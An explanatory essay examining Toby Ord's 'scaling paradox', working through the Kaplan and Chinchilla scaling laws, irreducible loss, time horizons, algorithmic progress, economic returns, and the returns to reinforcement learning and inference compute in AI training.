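# Toby Ord's scaling paradox: poor returns to compute and rapid AI progress

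## What is the scaling paradox, and how poor are the returns to compute?

Since about 2020, AI companies have improved their language models largely by scaling them up with more computing power, more text to learn from, and more parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, named the scaling paradox in *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2025. The paradox is that scaling was a large part of why AI became much more capable, yet the statistical laws that led companies to scale describe very poor returns, with each modest improvement requiring an enormous multiple of the resources already used.

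Few people dispute that AI has progressed. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, produced plainly better output than GPT-2, and not just on a technical metric. The returns to compute are harder to judge, because how poor they look depends on what one measures.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI model. Ord's main calculation concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model's loss is its average error at this task, measured on a logarithmic scale, and lower is better. Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model receives a reward for correct or useful outputs. They can also use more compute each time someone uses the finished model, for example by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which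 is called inference scaling.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. The best-known are power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, as the area of a square varies as the second power of its side. A power law is a straight line on a chart where both axes are logarithmic, meaning that each equal step along an axis multiplies the value by a fixed amount instead of adding to it.

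### A million times the compute

Ord starts from the scaling law that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When they allocated each compute budget optimally, loss varied as compute to the power −0.050. When only data limited performance, loss varied as dataset size to the power −0.095, and when only model size did, it varied as the number of parameters to the power −0.076.

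Powers like these are hard to picture, so Ord rearranges them. Define accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Accuracy then grows as compute to the power 0.050, which is to say as the 20th root of compute. Now turn the relation round and ask how much compute a given accuracy takes:

compute = k × accuracy²⁰

Here k is a constant. Doubling the accuracy requires 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, times as much compute. By the same method, the data required grows as roughly the 11th power of accuracy, and the number of parameters as roughly the 13th.

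The chart that Kaplan and colleagues published also shows this result. Loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises by a factor of a million, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations). This is easy to miss because the horizontal axis covers many powers of ten and the vertical axis only about half of one, but both are stretched to fill the frame. The line therefore runs from corner to corner and looks like a steady decline towards zero.

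Kaplan and colleagues write that power laws mean diminishing returns, and they give the example that doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by only 5%. Ord inverted the law to show how much more compute a given reduction in loss requires. The factor of a million is a round number, though, and it is very sensitive to small changes in the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues also derive an exponent of 0.054 from their model of how training proceeds, and the factor would then still be about 375,000. They report 0.057 for training with a fixed batch size (the amount of text between updates to the model), which would still make it about 190,000.

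Ord told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that developers have halved the error once by using a million times the compute. Halving it again would take a million times more, he said, and if they wanted yet another halving, "probably it's game over".

### Generations, o1 and intractable problems

Ord's other evidence does not depend on the 20th power. According to his essay, training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so each model took roughly 70 times the compute of the one before. Each was noticeably better than the last, but Ord remarks that anywhere else in life, we would certainly hope to notice an improvement after putting in 70 times the resources. We would normally take repeatedly needing such increases as proof that things were going badly, he adds.

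Ord's other example is a chart from OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The chart plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a set of mathematics problems for elite high-school students, against the compute used in training and, in a second panel, the compute used in answering. Both panels show accuracy rising in a straight line, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic and the vertical axis is linear. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore adds the same number of percentage points, so equal gains in accuracy need exponentially more compute.

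Ord argues that algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reach the same result with less compute, does not change how poorly quality scales with compute. He cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that training compute grew about fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year. Together, these increased effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress, about twelvefold a year. But the threefold saving only lowers the constant factor in the relationship between compute and quality, so improving quality still takes exponentially more compute.

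Ord compares these returns to compute with intractable problems in computer science. Roughly, computer scientists call a problem tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow no faster than some fixed power of its size (polynomial growth), and intractable if they grow exponentially. Exponential growth is typical of brute force, where a program tries every possible solution. The o1 chart shows exponential growth, so it counts as intractable by this definition. The scaling laws count as tractable because their growth is polynomial, but they involve a 20th power, and Ord points out that the powers computer scientists meet in practice are rarely higher than 3.

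The comparison is suggestive but loose, because Ord's 20th power depends on how he defines accuracy. The time needed to plan a delivery route can grow exponentially with the number of stops, which anyone can count. Ord instead relates compute to accuracy, which he defines as the reciprocal of the loss, and a different definition would give a different power. So it matters a good deal whether halving the loss is a sensible unit of improvement.

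### Loss is already a logarithm

The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, measured in nats. The exponential of the loss is the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token.

A loss of 6 nats is a perplexity of about 403, and a loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20. This means the typical probability that the model gave to the right token rose from about a quarter of 1% to about 5%. Accuracy doubled on Ord's measure but rose twentyfold when measured by this probability, for the same models and the same millionfold increase in compute.

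Perplexity is not obviously a better measure. Kaplan and colleagues expect that changing how text is split into tokens would rescale the loss by an overall factor. Suppose the tokens became twice as long, so that every loss per token doubled. A fall in loss from 6 to 3 would become a fall from 12 to 6, and perplexity would fall about 400-fold instead of twentyfold, although the models had not changed. The loss would still halve, which is a point in favour of Ord's choice. Even the twentyfold improvement in perplexity is a poor return on a millionfold increase in compute.

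### The floor under the loss

Ratios of losses have a different weakness, which appears in Ord's remarks on a later and more influential set of scaling laws. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at the AI company DeepMind to find the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and data. They found that both should increase in equal proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute. The results became known as the Chinchilla scaling laws.

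Ord argues that returns to compute are, if anything, even poorer in the Chinchilla paper. Its curve of the lowest loss at each level of compute flattens on logarithmic axes instead of staying straight. Ord infers that the resources needed to lower the loss grow faster than any power law would predict.

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted suggests a milder reading:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

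L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because no model, however large, could always predict a writer's next word.

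A constant like E bends the line on its own. Put the published constants into the formula, with the best split between parameters and data, and the loss comes out at about 3.5 for 10¹⁸ operations, 2.6 for 10²⁰, 2.1 for 10²² and 1.9 for 10²⁴. Each hundredfold step lowers the total by a smaller percentage than the last, which is the flattening that Ord noticed. The part above the floor behaves quite differently. It goes from about 1.85 to 0.91, 0.45 and 0.22, so each hundredfold step slightly more than halves it. (The floor may not explain the whole bend. Hoffmann and colleagues report some curvature that they left for future work.)

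Halving only the reducible part of the loss takes about 90 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues do not give this figure, but it follows from their constants. Training compute is about 6 × N × D. With the best split between N and D, both penalty terms shrink in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is about −0.154. Compute must therefore grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/0.154 to halve them.

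The figure of 90 is uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that rounding the exponents for publication had made the formula even worse. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes another fit, to 217 runs of less than 10²¹ operations each. The last column below is again calculated from the exponents, not taken from the papers.

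| Fit | Irreducible loss E | α | β | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | about 91× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.339 | 0.285 | about 88× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.348 | 0.366 | about 49× |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.905 | 0.351 | 0.459 | about 33× |

Returns look better when a fit has a higher floor. This is a serious limitation of reducible loss as a measure, because researchers can only infer the floor by extrapolating from models that are still some way above it. A model with a loss of 2.0 has 0.31 nats of reducible loss under the published fit, but less than 0.1 under the most recent one.

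Ord is right about Chinchilla if we measure total loss. A model with a loss of 3 would have to reach 1.5 to halve it again, which is below every floor in the table, so no amount of compute would get it there. But Kaplan and colleagues give a good reason to measure only the reducible part of the loss. Their formula has no floor, but they knew that the trend must level off eventually, and made a very uncertain guess that it would do so at 1.7 nats per token. They then imagined adding a random string of tokens to every passage in the dataset. This would raise every model's loss by the same amount and make it harder to halve, although no model had become worse at language. In that case, they write, the distance from the noise floor would be a more meaningful measure, and even a small decrease in that distance might represent a significant boost in quality. The same reasoning applies to ordinary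 text, which already contains some noise of this kind.

Whether the scaling law includes a floor makes a large difference to how the progress of the GPT series looks. Under the law without a floor, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by about 19%, which sounds small for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Under the published Chinchilla constants, the same increase removes nearly half of the loss above the floor, which is the part a model can still reduce by learning to predict text better. Both figures assume an ideal split between model size and data, which GPT-3 did not have.

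The exponents 0.050 and 0.154 should be compared with caution, because the floor is not the only difference between the two teams' methods. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions, along with the compute spent on them, while Hoffmann and colleagues included both. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such laws as local empirical models, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

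Still, the returns diminish steeply on every version of the loss. Even halving just the reducible part twice takes about 8,000 times the compute with the published constants, and the second halving removes only half as many nats as the first. The factor of a million applies only to the ratio of total losses under a scaling law with no floor, so it isn't a general measure of how badly AI scales.

### No natural units

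Ord has since qualified the claim, writing in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a public question-and-answer session, that all kinds of compute scaling are quite inefficient "on most standard metrics". This leaves open how far those metrics can be relied on.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that to say progress is slowing or returns are diminishing, we need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks AI has no such scale. Loss precisely measures something related to ability, much as reaction time does in people, but a person who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score based on many benchmarks, is little better, because the size of its units comes from the assumptions of its statistical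 model.

The most striking case is the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, estimates it from a large set of tasks, mostly in software. Lewis observes that a model's time horizon doubles with about every 6 percentage points that it gains in the share of those tasks it completes. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute added 25 points. On a chart of scores this would be the o1 pattern over again, with exponentially more compute for each equal gain. But 25 points is a little over four doublings, so the time horizon would grow about eighteenfold for every tenfold increase in compute. The same models on the same tasks would show diminishing returns on one chart and increasing returns on the other. (At 10 points per tenfold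 increase, returns would diminish on both.)

Lewis does not conclude that the time horizon is the true scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If those minutes were units of ability, this single upgrade would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined, which is hard to believe.

This objection weakens the factor of a million more than the paradox itself. Lewis grants that we can usually tell from the measurements which of two models is better, just not by how much. The objection also applies to both of Ord's facts. Ord judges recent progress impressive mostly on qualitative grounds, by what the models can do, but judges the returns poor by loss and benchmark scores. Part of the tension between the two facts comes from this difference in measures. Kaplan and colleagues gave a similar warning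 in 2020, writing that smooth improvements in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability.

Compute, at least, has natural units, because we can count operations and add up what they cost. On Ord's figures, each GPT generation used about 70 times as many operations as the one before. Whether that was a bad deal depends on what the better models were worth, which the loss curve doesn't measure.

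## How can AI improve quickly if the returns to compute are so poor?

Ord's main answer is that the resources used for AI grew so fast that progress has been impressive per year, though not per unit of resources. He also thinks the economic value of AI may rise faster than its measured quality, and that AI may eventually be able to improve itself. Other researchers have since added an argument about reliability on long tasks and have complicated Ord's view of algorithmic progress.

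### Fast-growing inputs

Under a power law, loss falls by a fixed percentage each time compute grows by a fixed factor. So if compute grows by the same factor every year, loss falls by the same percentage every year, even if the exponent is small.

At the growth rates Ord cites, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. With the disputed exponent of 0.05, a year of progress therefore multiplies the loss by 12 to the power −0.05, or about 0.88. The table illustrates the effect of these rates and is not Ord's own calculation. Its last column uses the published Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 for the reducible part of the loss.

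| What improves | Growth per year | Fall in loss per year | Years to halve the loss | Years to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms | 12× | about 12% | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Compute alone | 4× | about 7% | 10 | 3.2 |
| Algorithms alone | 3× | about 5% | 12.6 | 4.1 |

Halving the loss in 5.6 years is quick progress, but by the end developers would be using about 2,300 times as much physical compute as at the start. Growing inputs therefore account for fast progress, but only while they keep growing.

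Ord thinks this is what impressed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, an author of the Kaplan paper who now runs Anthropic. In the Forethought essay, he suggests they saw a lot of room to increase compute. A large company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the run could be worth the money if the result might one day replace more than half of all human labour.

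Developers can't scale up training indefinitely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a leading training run uses about $500 million of compute, and expects the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. It says chips and electricity could probably support the current rate of growth until 2030, when the largest runs would use about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. It considers continued funding from investors less certain. Good text is also running short, since the public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens of it and developers already train on datasets approaching that size.

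With an exponent of 0.05, a further 10,000-fold increase in compute would lower the loss by 37%. With the Chinchilla exponent, the same increase would remove about three quarters of the reducible loss. So there may be room for substantial progress even if the returns to compute stay this poor.

### Better algorithms

Ord discounts better algorithms because they only lower the constant k in his formula, and computer scientists would not be very impressed by an exponential-time algorithm whose constant kept getting smaller.

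That comparison seems too harsh. Dividing k by three once is a minor gain, but doing so every year has the same effect as tripling compute every year. After 12.6 years, the yearly reductions multiply to a factor of a million, enough to double accuracy on Ord's measure with no extra compute. It matters more whether these gains would continue if compute stopped growing.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give some reason to doubt it. They began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gains came from, they took a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements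 raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, including the move to Transformers from an older type of network called an LSTM, they raised it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

The rest of the gain seems to depend on scale. When the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at an easy loss target to 29 times at a harder one. The team's extrapolation to 2023 levels of compute put it at 352 times. Switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between model size and data added another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the efficiency gains the team could account for.

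This means Ord is wrong if he intends a general rule about algorithms, because the Transformer improved the exponent itself. But he is mostly right about the period he was discussing. Kaplan and colleagues measured their scaling laws on Transformers, so the 0.05 exponent already includes that improvement. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later improvements from a modern Transformer, its exponent hardly changed. The Chinchilla correction is an exception because its benefit grows with scale, although it doesn't simply change the exponent.

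The finding complicates the division into fourfold growth from compute and threefold growth from algorithms. If some algorithms work better at larger scale, part of the measured algorithmic progress comes from adding compute. The bottom row of the table, where algorithms improve at the same pace while compute stays fixed, is then too optimistic. The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models whose efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers.

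The team extrapolated these results a long way, from models with under 30 million parameters to models trained with about a million times as much compute. It also ran no experiments on training data and covered innovations only up to 2023. Algorithms may have contributed more since then. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all stages of development.

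### Reliability on long tasks

A different explanation, which is not in Ord's essay, is that small gains in accuracy can make a large difference to the length of task an AI can finish. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then pⁿ. The longest task it can complete half the time has

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

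steps. At p = 0.99 this is about 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 it is about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a benchmark of short questions, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues on this basis that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. This is right, but the returns to compute can't be worked out from the formula. When p is close to 1, the length of task is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling the length means halving the error rate. If halving the error rate took 90 times the compute, as halving the reducible loss does with the published Chinchilla constants, doubling the length would too. Compounding makes each remaining error more harmful, and so more useful to remove, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to remove it.

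Experiments are therefore needed to find out how quickly errors fall as models grow. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tried, which had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Larger models stayed correct for considerably longer, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish, but the team chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in each model family.

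The experiments also showed that p is not constant. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models, including some with over 200 billion parameters, were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem, and they could handle far more steps at once. In a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on such an artificial task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also note that their measure does not account for models correcting their own mistakes.

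On more realistic tasks, the failure rate appears to change in the opposite direction. Ord had earlier proposed that AI agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that counts against this. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

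S(t) = exp(−(λt)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the overall failure rate and k sets how that rate changes during the task. The rate is constant when k = 1 and declines when k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

One possible reason the overall failure rate declines over time is that the data mix tasks that suit an agent with tasks that don't. Early failures are mostly on the unsuitable tasks, so the overall rate falls even if the rate on each task is constant.

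The value of k strongly affects how reliable an agent is on short tasks. An agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to about nine minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of up to about half a minute if k = 0.6. It is unclear from the data which is closer to the truth. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long.

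Newer models improved because λ fell, while k hardly changed. Time horizons therefore grew as the overall failure rate fell, much as the simple formula would suggest. But a long 50% horizon is weak evidence that a model is reliable enough for work where errors have serious consequences.

### Economic value

Ord suggests that financial returns might rise much faster than technical measures of quality. If doubling resources more than doubled revenue, we would expect a few companies each to invest as much as they could, which is roughly what has happened.

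Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a bolder version of this argument a month later in *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025). He says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which concedes most of what Ord says about diminishing returns. But he also says that the value of linear increases in intelligence is "super-exponential", and so sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

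The argument depends heavily on the second claim. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources R, and value grows exponentially with intelligence, then value grows as R to some power c. Doubling the resources more than doubles the value only if c is greater than 1. If value grew super-exponentially with intelligence, doubling the resources would eventually more than double the value, but Altman offers no measurements showing that value grows this fast.

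*A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), reports that the company had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualised revenue over the same years was $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion. Friar describes a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models bring in customers, and revenue pays for more compute. Friar believes OpenAI would have grown even faster with more compute.

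When a reader raised these figures in the thread by Tremlett and Ord, Ord doubted that compute had caused the revenue. If it had, the exponent linking them would be almost exactly 1, compared with 0.05 for compute and loss. It would also have had to stay there while OpenAI shifted its spending from pretraining towards RL and inference. Ord thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, and doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue. Friar partly supports this view, as she writes that OpenAI commits capital in stages "against real demand signals".

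Compute and revenue could also rise together even if the models never improved. Some of the compute presumably goes to answering customers' requests, and twice as many customers need about twice as many chips. Three years of totals from one company are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks that took about 25 minutes, and randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or none. Access to a model raised base earnings per minute by 81%. The choice of model mattered much less, since ten times the training compute cut the time taken by only 6.3%. At that rate, halving the time would take more than ten billion times the compute, far more than Ord's factor of a million.

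Merali probably understates the value of better models. Participants used a plain chat window with few tools, and the study could not count work that people would only hand over to a more capable system. The models' own output improved with compute, but the quality of the work people submitted with their help did not. Even a small percentage saving is worth a lot of money across a whole economy, which is close to Ord's point about headroom. Merali estimates that continued scaling could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade.

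However, AI could be valuable to society without earning much revenue for the company that paid for the compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will erode the advantage of the biggest spenders. They compare a leading developer, whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on training. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The leader pulls ahead at first, but both models' losses fall towards the same floor, so the gap must eventually shrink. The gap peaks after roughly three years with a Chinchilla-style law, and after about ten with Kaplan's exponent of 0.057. If customers could get nearly the same quality from a much cheaper model, the leader would struggle to recover its costs.

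The evidence for convergence is mixed. When Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared models by price, they found that cheap models had rapidly caught up with the best on a knowledge benchmark, but when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. They also accept that small differences in loss may matter a great deal in competitive settings, and that their model may not hold for RL or for training on AI-generated data. Later work on algorithmic progress, with the same lead author, raises another difficulty. In the convergence model, both developers benefit equally from better algorithms, but if the benefit grows with scale, the leader gains more.

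### Self-improvement and more efficient learning

Ord also suggests that scaling may only need to continue until AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. The systems could then look for better algorithms, which would make them more capable and help them find further improvements. The inefficiency of scaling would matter less if scaling only had to get AI to the start of this process.

Such a feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration, because good ideas may become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In their model, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents launched, though they think the figure has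 been rising.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that algorithms that work better at larger scale make an acceleration driven by software alone harder. In such an acceleration, algorithms would improve much faster than anyone could build data centres, so compute would stay nearly fixed. But past estimates of algorithmic progress come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some of the gains they measured depended on that growth. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. Researchers who discovered it during an acceleration would get only the benefit available at the scale they already had.

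Davidson nevertheless expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably compare each model with one from a year or less before, when compute was perhaps a third as large. In another invented example, correcting for the effect lowers a measured gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times. Davidson is guessing how companies make the comparison, and asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

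Someone, human or AI, might also find a method of learning with a better exponent. Ord points out that people become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet, which means much more efficient learning must be possible. Whoever found such a method could immediately run it in data centres built for the inefficient one, and capabilities might jump. The move from LSTMs to Transformers is a partial precedent. It also suggests that a better method could be hard to recognise, because a method whose advantage grows with scale may perform only slightly better, or even worse, in a small experiment.

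## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning give better returns?

Since late 2024, much of the progress in AI has come from RL training and inference scaling, which the pretraining laws do not describe. Ord thinks pretraining had largely stalled by then. OpenAI used about ten times more pretraining for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4, and then quietly retired the model. In a series of essays from 2025, Ord argues that the newer kinds of scaling don't give better returns. If they did, the tiny pretraining exponent would matter much less.

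### Paying for longer reasoning

A model that reasons for longer uses more compute because it writes more tokens before its final answer. Ord finds that several other models follow the logarithmic pattern shown in OpenAI's o1 chart. Using 100 times the inference compute often raises a model's benchmark score from about 20% to about 80%, though some models level off sooner.

In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord points out that researchers got a similar line by brute force, running a model up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best answer. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, so outsiders can't tell how much better.

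Ord's most vivid example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for language models. OpenAI's o3-preview, an early version of o3, scored 88% on its high-compute setting, at a cost of about $3,000 a puzzle. Ord estimated that an untrained person would do one for $3, though ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, says in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that it paid people about $5. A few months later, Ord (2025) noticed that ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the low-compute setting from $20 to $200 a puzzle, which presumably put the high-compute setting at $30,000.

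Inference also differs from training in that the cost recurs with every use. Leaving out constant factors, Ord writes the compute a model uses over its lifetime as

C ≈ N × D + R + d × N × I

N is the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens, R the compute for RL and other later training, d the number of answers the model gives, and I the number of tokens per answer. With round numbers for a model like GPT-4 (N = 10¹², D = 10¹³, I = 1,000), answering uses more compute than pretraining after 10 billion answers. If each answer were 100 times as long, this would happen after 100 million. Having more customers reduces the training compute per customer, but each customer's answers still require compute.

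Longer reasoning can't fully replace training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 takes about 25 times as much inference compute. Performance also levels off beyond a certain number of tokens, so the best results still need both kinds of compute.

### Dividing up the gains

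Reasoning models combine the two new kinds of scaling, because RL teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. To separate their effects, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's accuracy against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through the points. The older model fell slightly below this line. Ord attributed that gap to RL, since it was the improvement at an equal number of tokens, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

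| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens as the older one. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, whose data Ord used, had credited RL with about half the gains. But they measured RL's effect by switching the reasoning off, and the model still wrote answers about twice as long as its predecessor's.

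These percentages are a better guide to how the compute behind the gains was used than to what caused the gains, because without RL the older model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and Ord says that comparing successive generations of reasoning models would be more important.

### Why RL was cheap at first

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates the returns to RL training from the two panels of the o1 chart. Over a roughly hundredfold increase in compute, more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Matching the gain from 10 times the inference compute therefore takes about 100 times the RL compute, and matching the gain from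 100 times the inference compute takes about 10,000 times.

In a chart from the launch of o3, accuracy on a similar test rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases 10,000-fold, which fits this rule. Ord also observes that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about 10 times as much RL training. o3 likewise needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, but this is weaker support because OpenAI has not said how much RL it used for GPT-5.

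RL was still good value because companies started with so little of it. Each row below shows a tenfold increase in RL compute, which by Ord's rule improves performance about as much as tripling inference compute. The first and third rows use Ord's figures, and the others follow from the same arithmetic.

| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
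| From 1% to 10% | 1.09× |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8× |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5× |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2× |

A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) as for pre-training. In October, Ord estimated that the industry had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He thinks another millionfold increase would improve models about as much as one GPT generation, but it would take five years of the world's electricity. He expected that the industry could afford perhaps one more tenfold increase.

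Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more inference is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve that way. But it calls the RL data thin, because Ord read the slopes off a few points on an unlabelled axis. In a much smaller-scale study, one RL method had more than twice the slope of another. Doubling the RL slope would close the gap between RL and inference, so the factor of 100 may describe OpenAI's early methods more than RL in general. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was such a small part of its costs.

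### One bit per answer

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord gives a reason to expect poor returns from RL. During pretraining, a model predicts a token and immediately sees the right one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each right token provides at most about 16 bits of information, and Ord estimates that about 3 of those bits are new to the model for most of its training.

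In the RL that companies use for mathematics and programming, a model writes a whole answer and then learns only whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is p, the average information in that result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when p is 0.5, and only about 0.08 when p is 0.99. Reasoning through a hard problem can take more than 10,000 tokens, so the model receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For the longest tasks that agents can manage, Ord guesses a million tokens. The model would then get roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute as in pretraining.

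These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord accepts that they may matter less than they seem. Developers can give partial credit, and one bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a careless internet comment.

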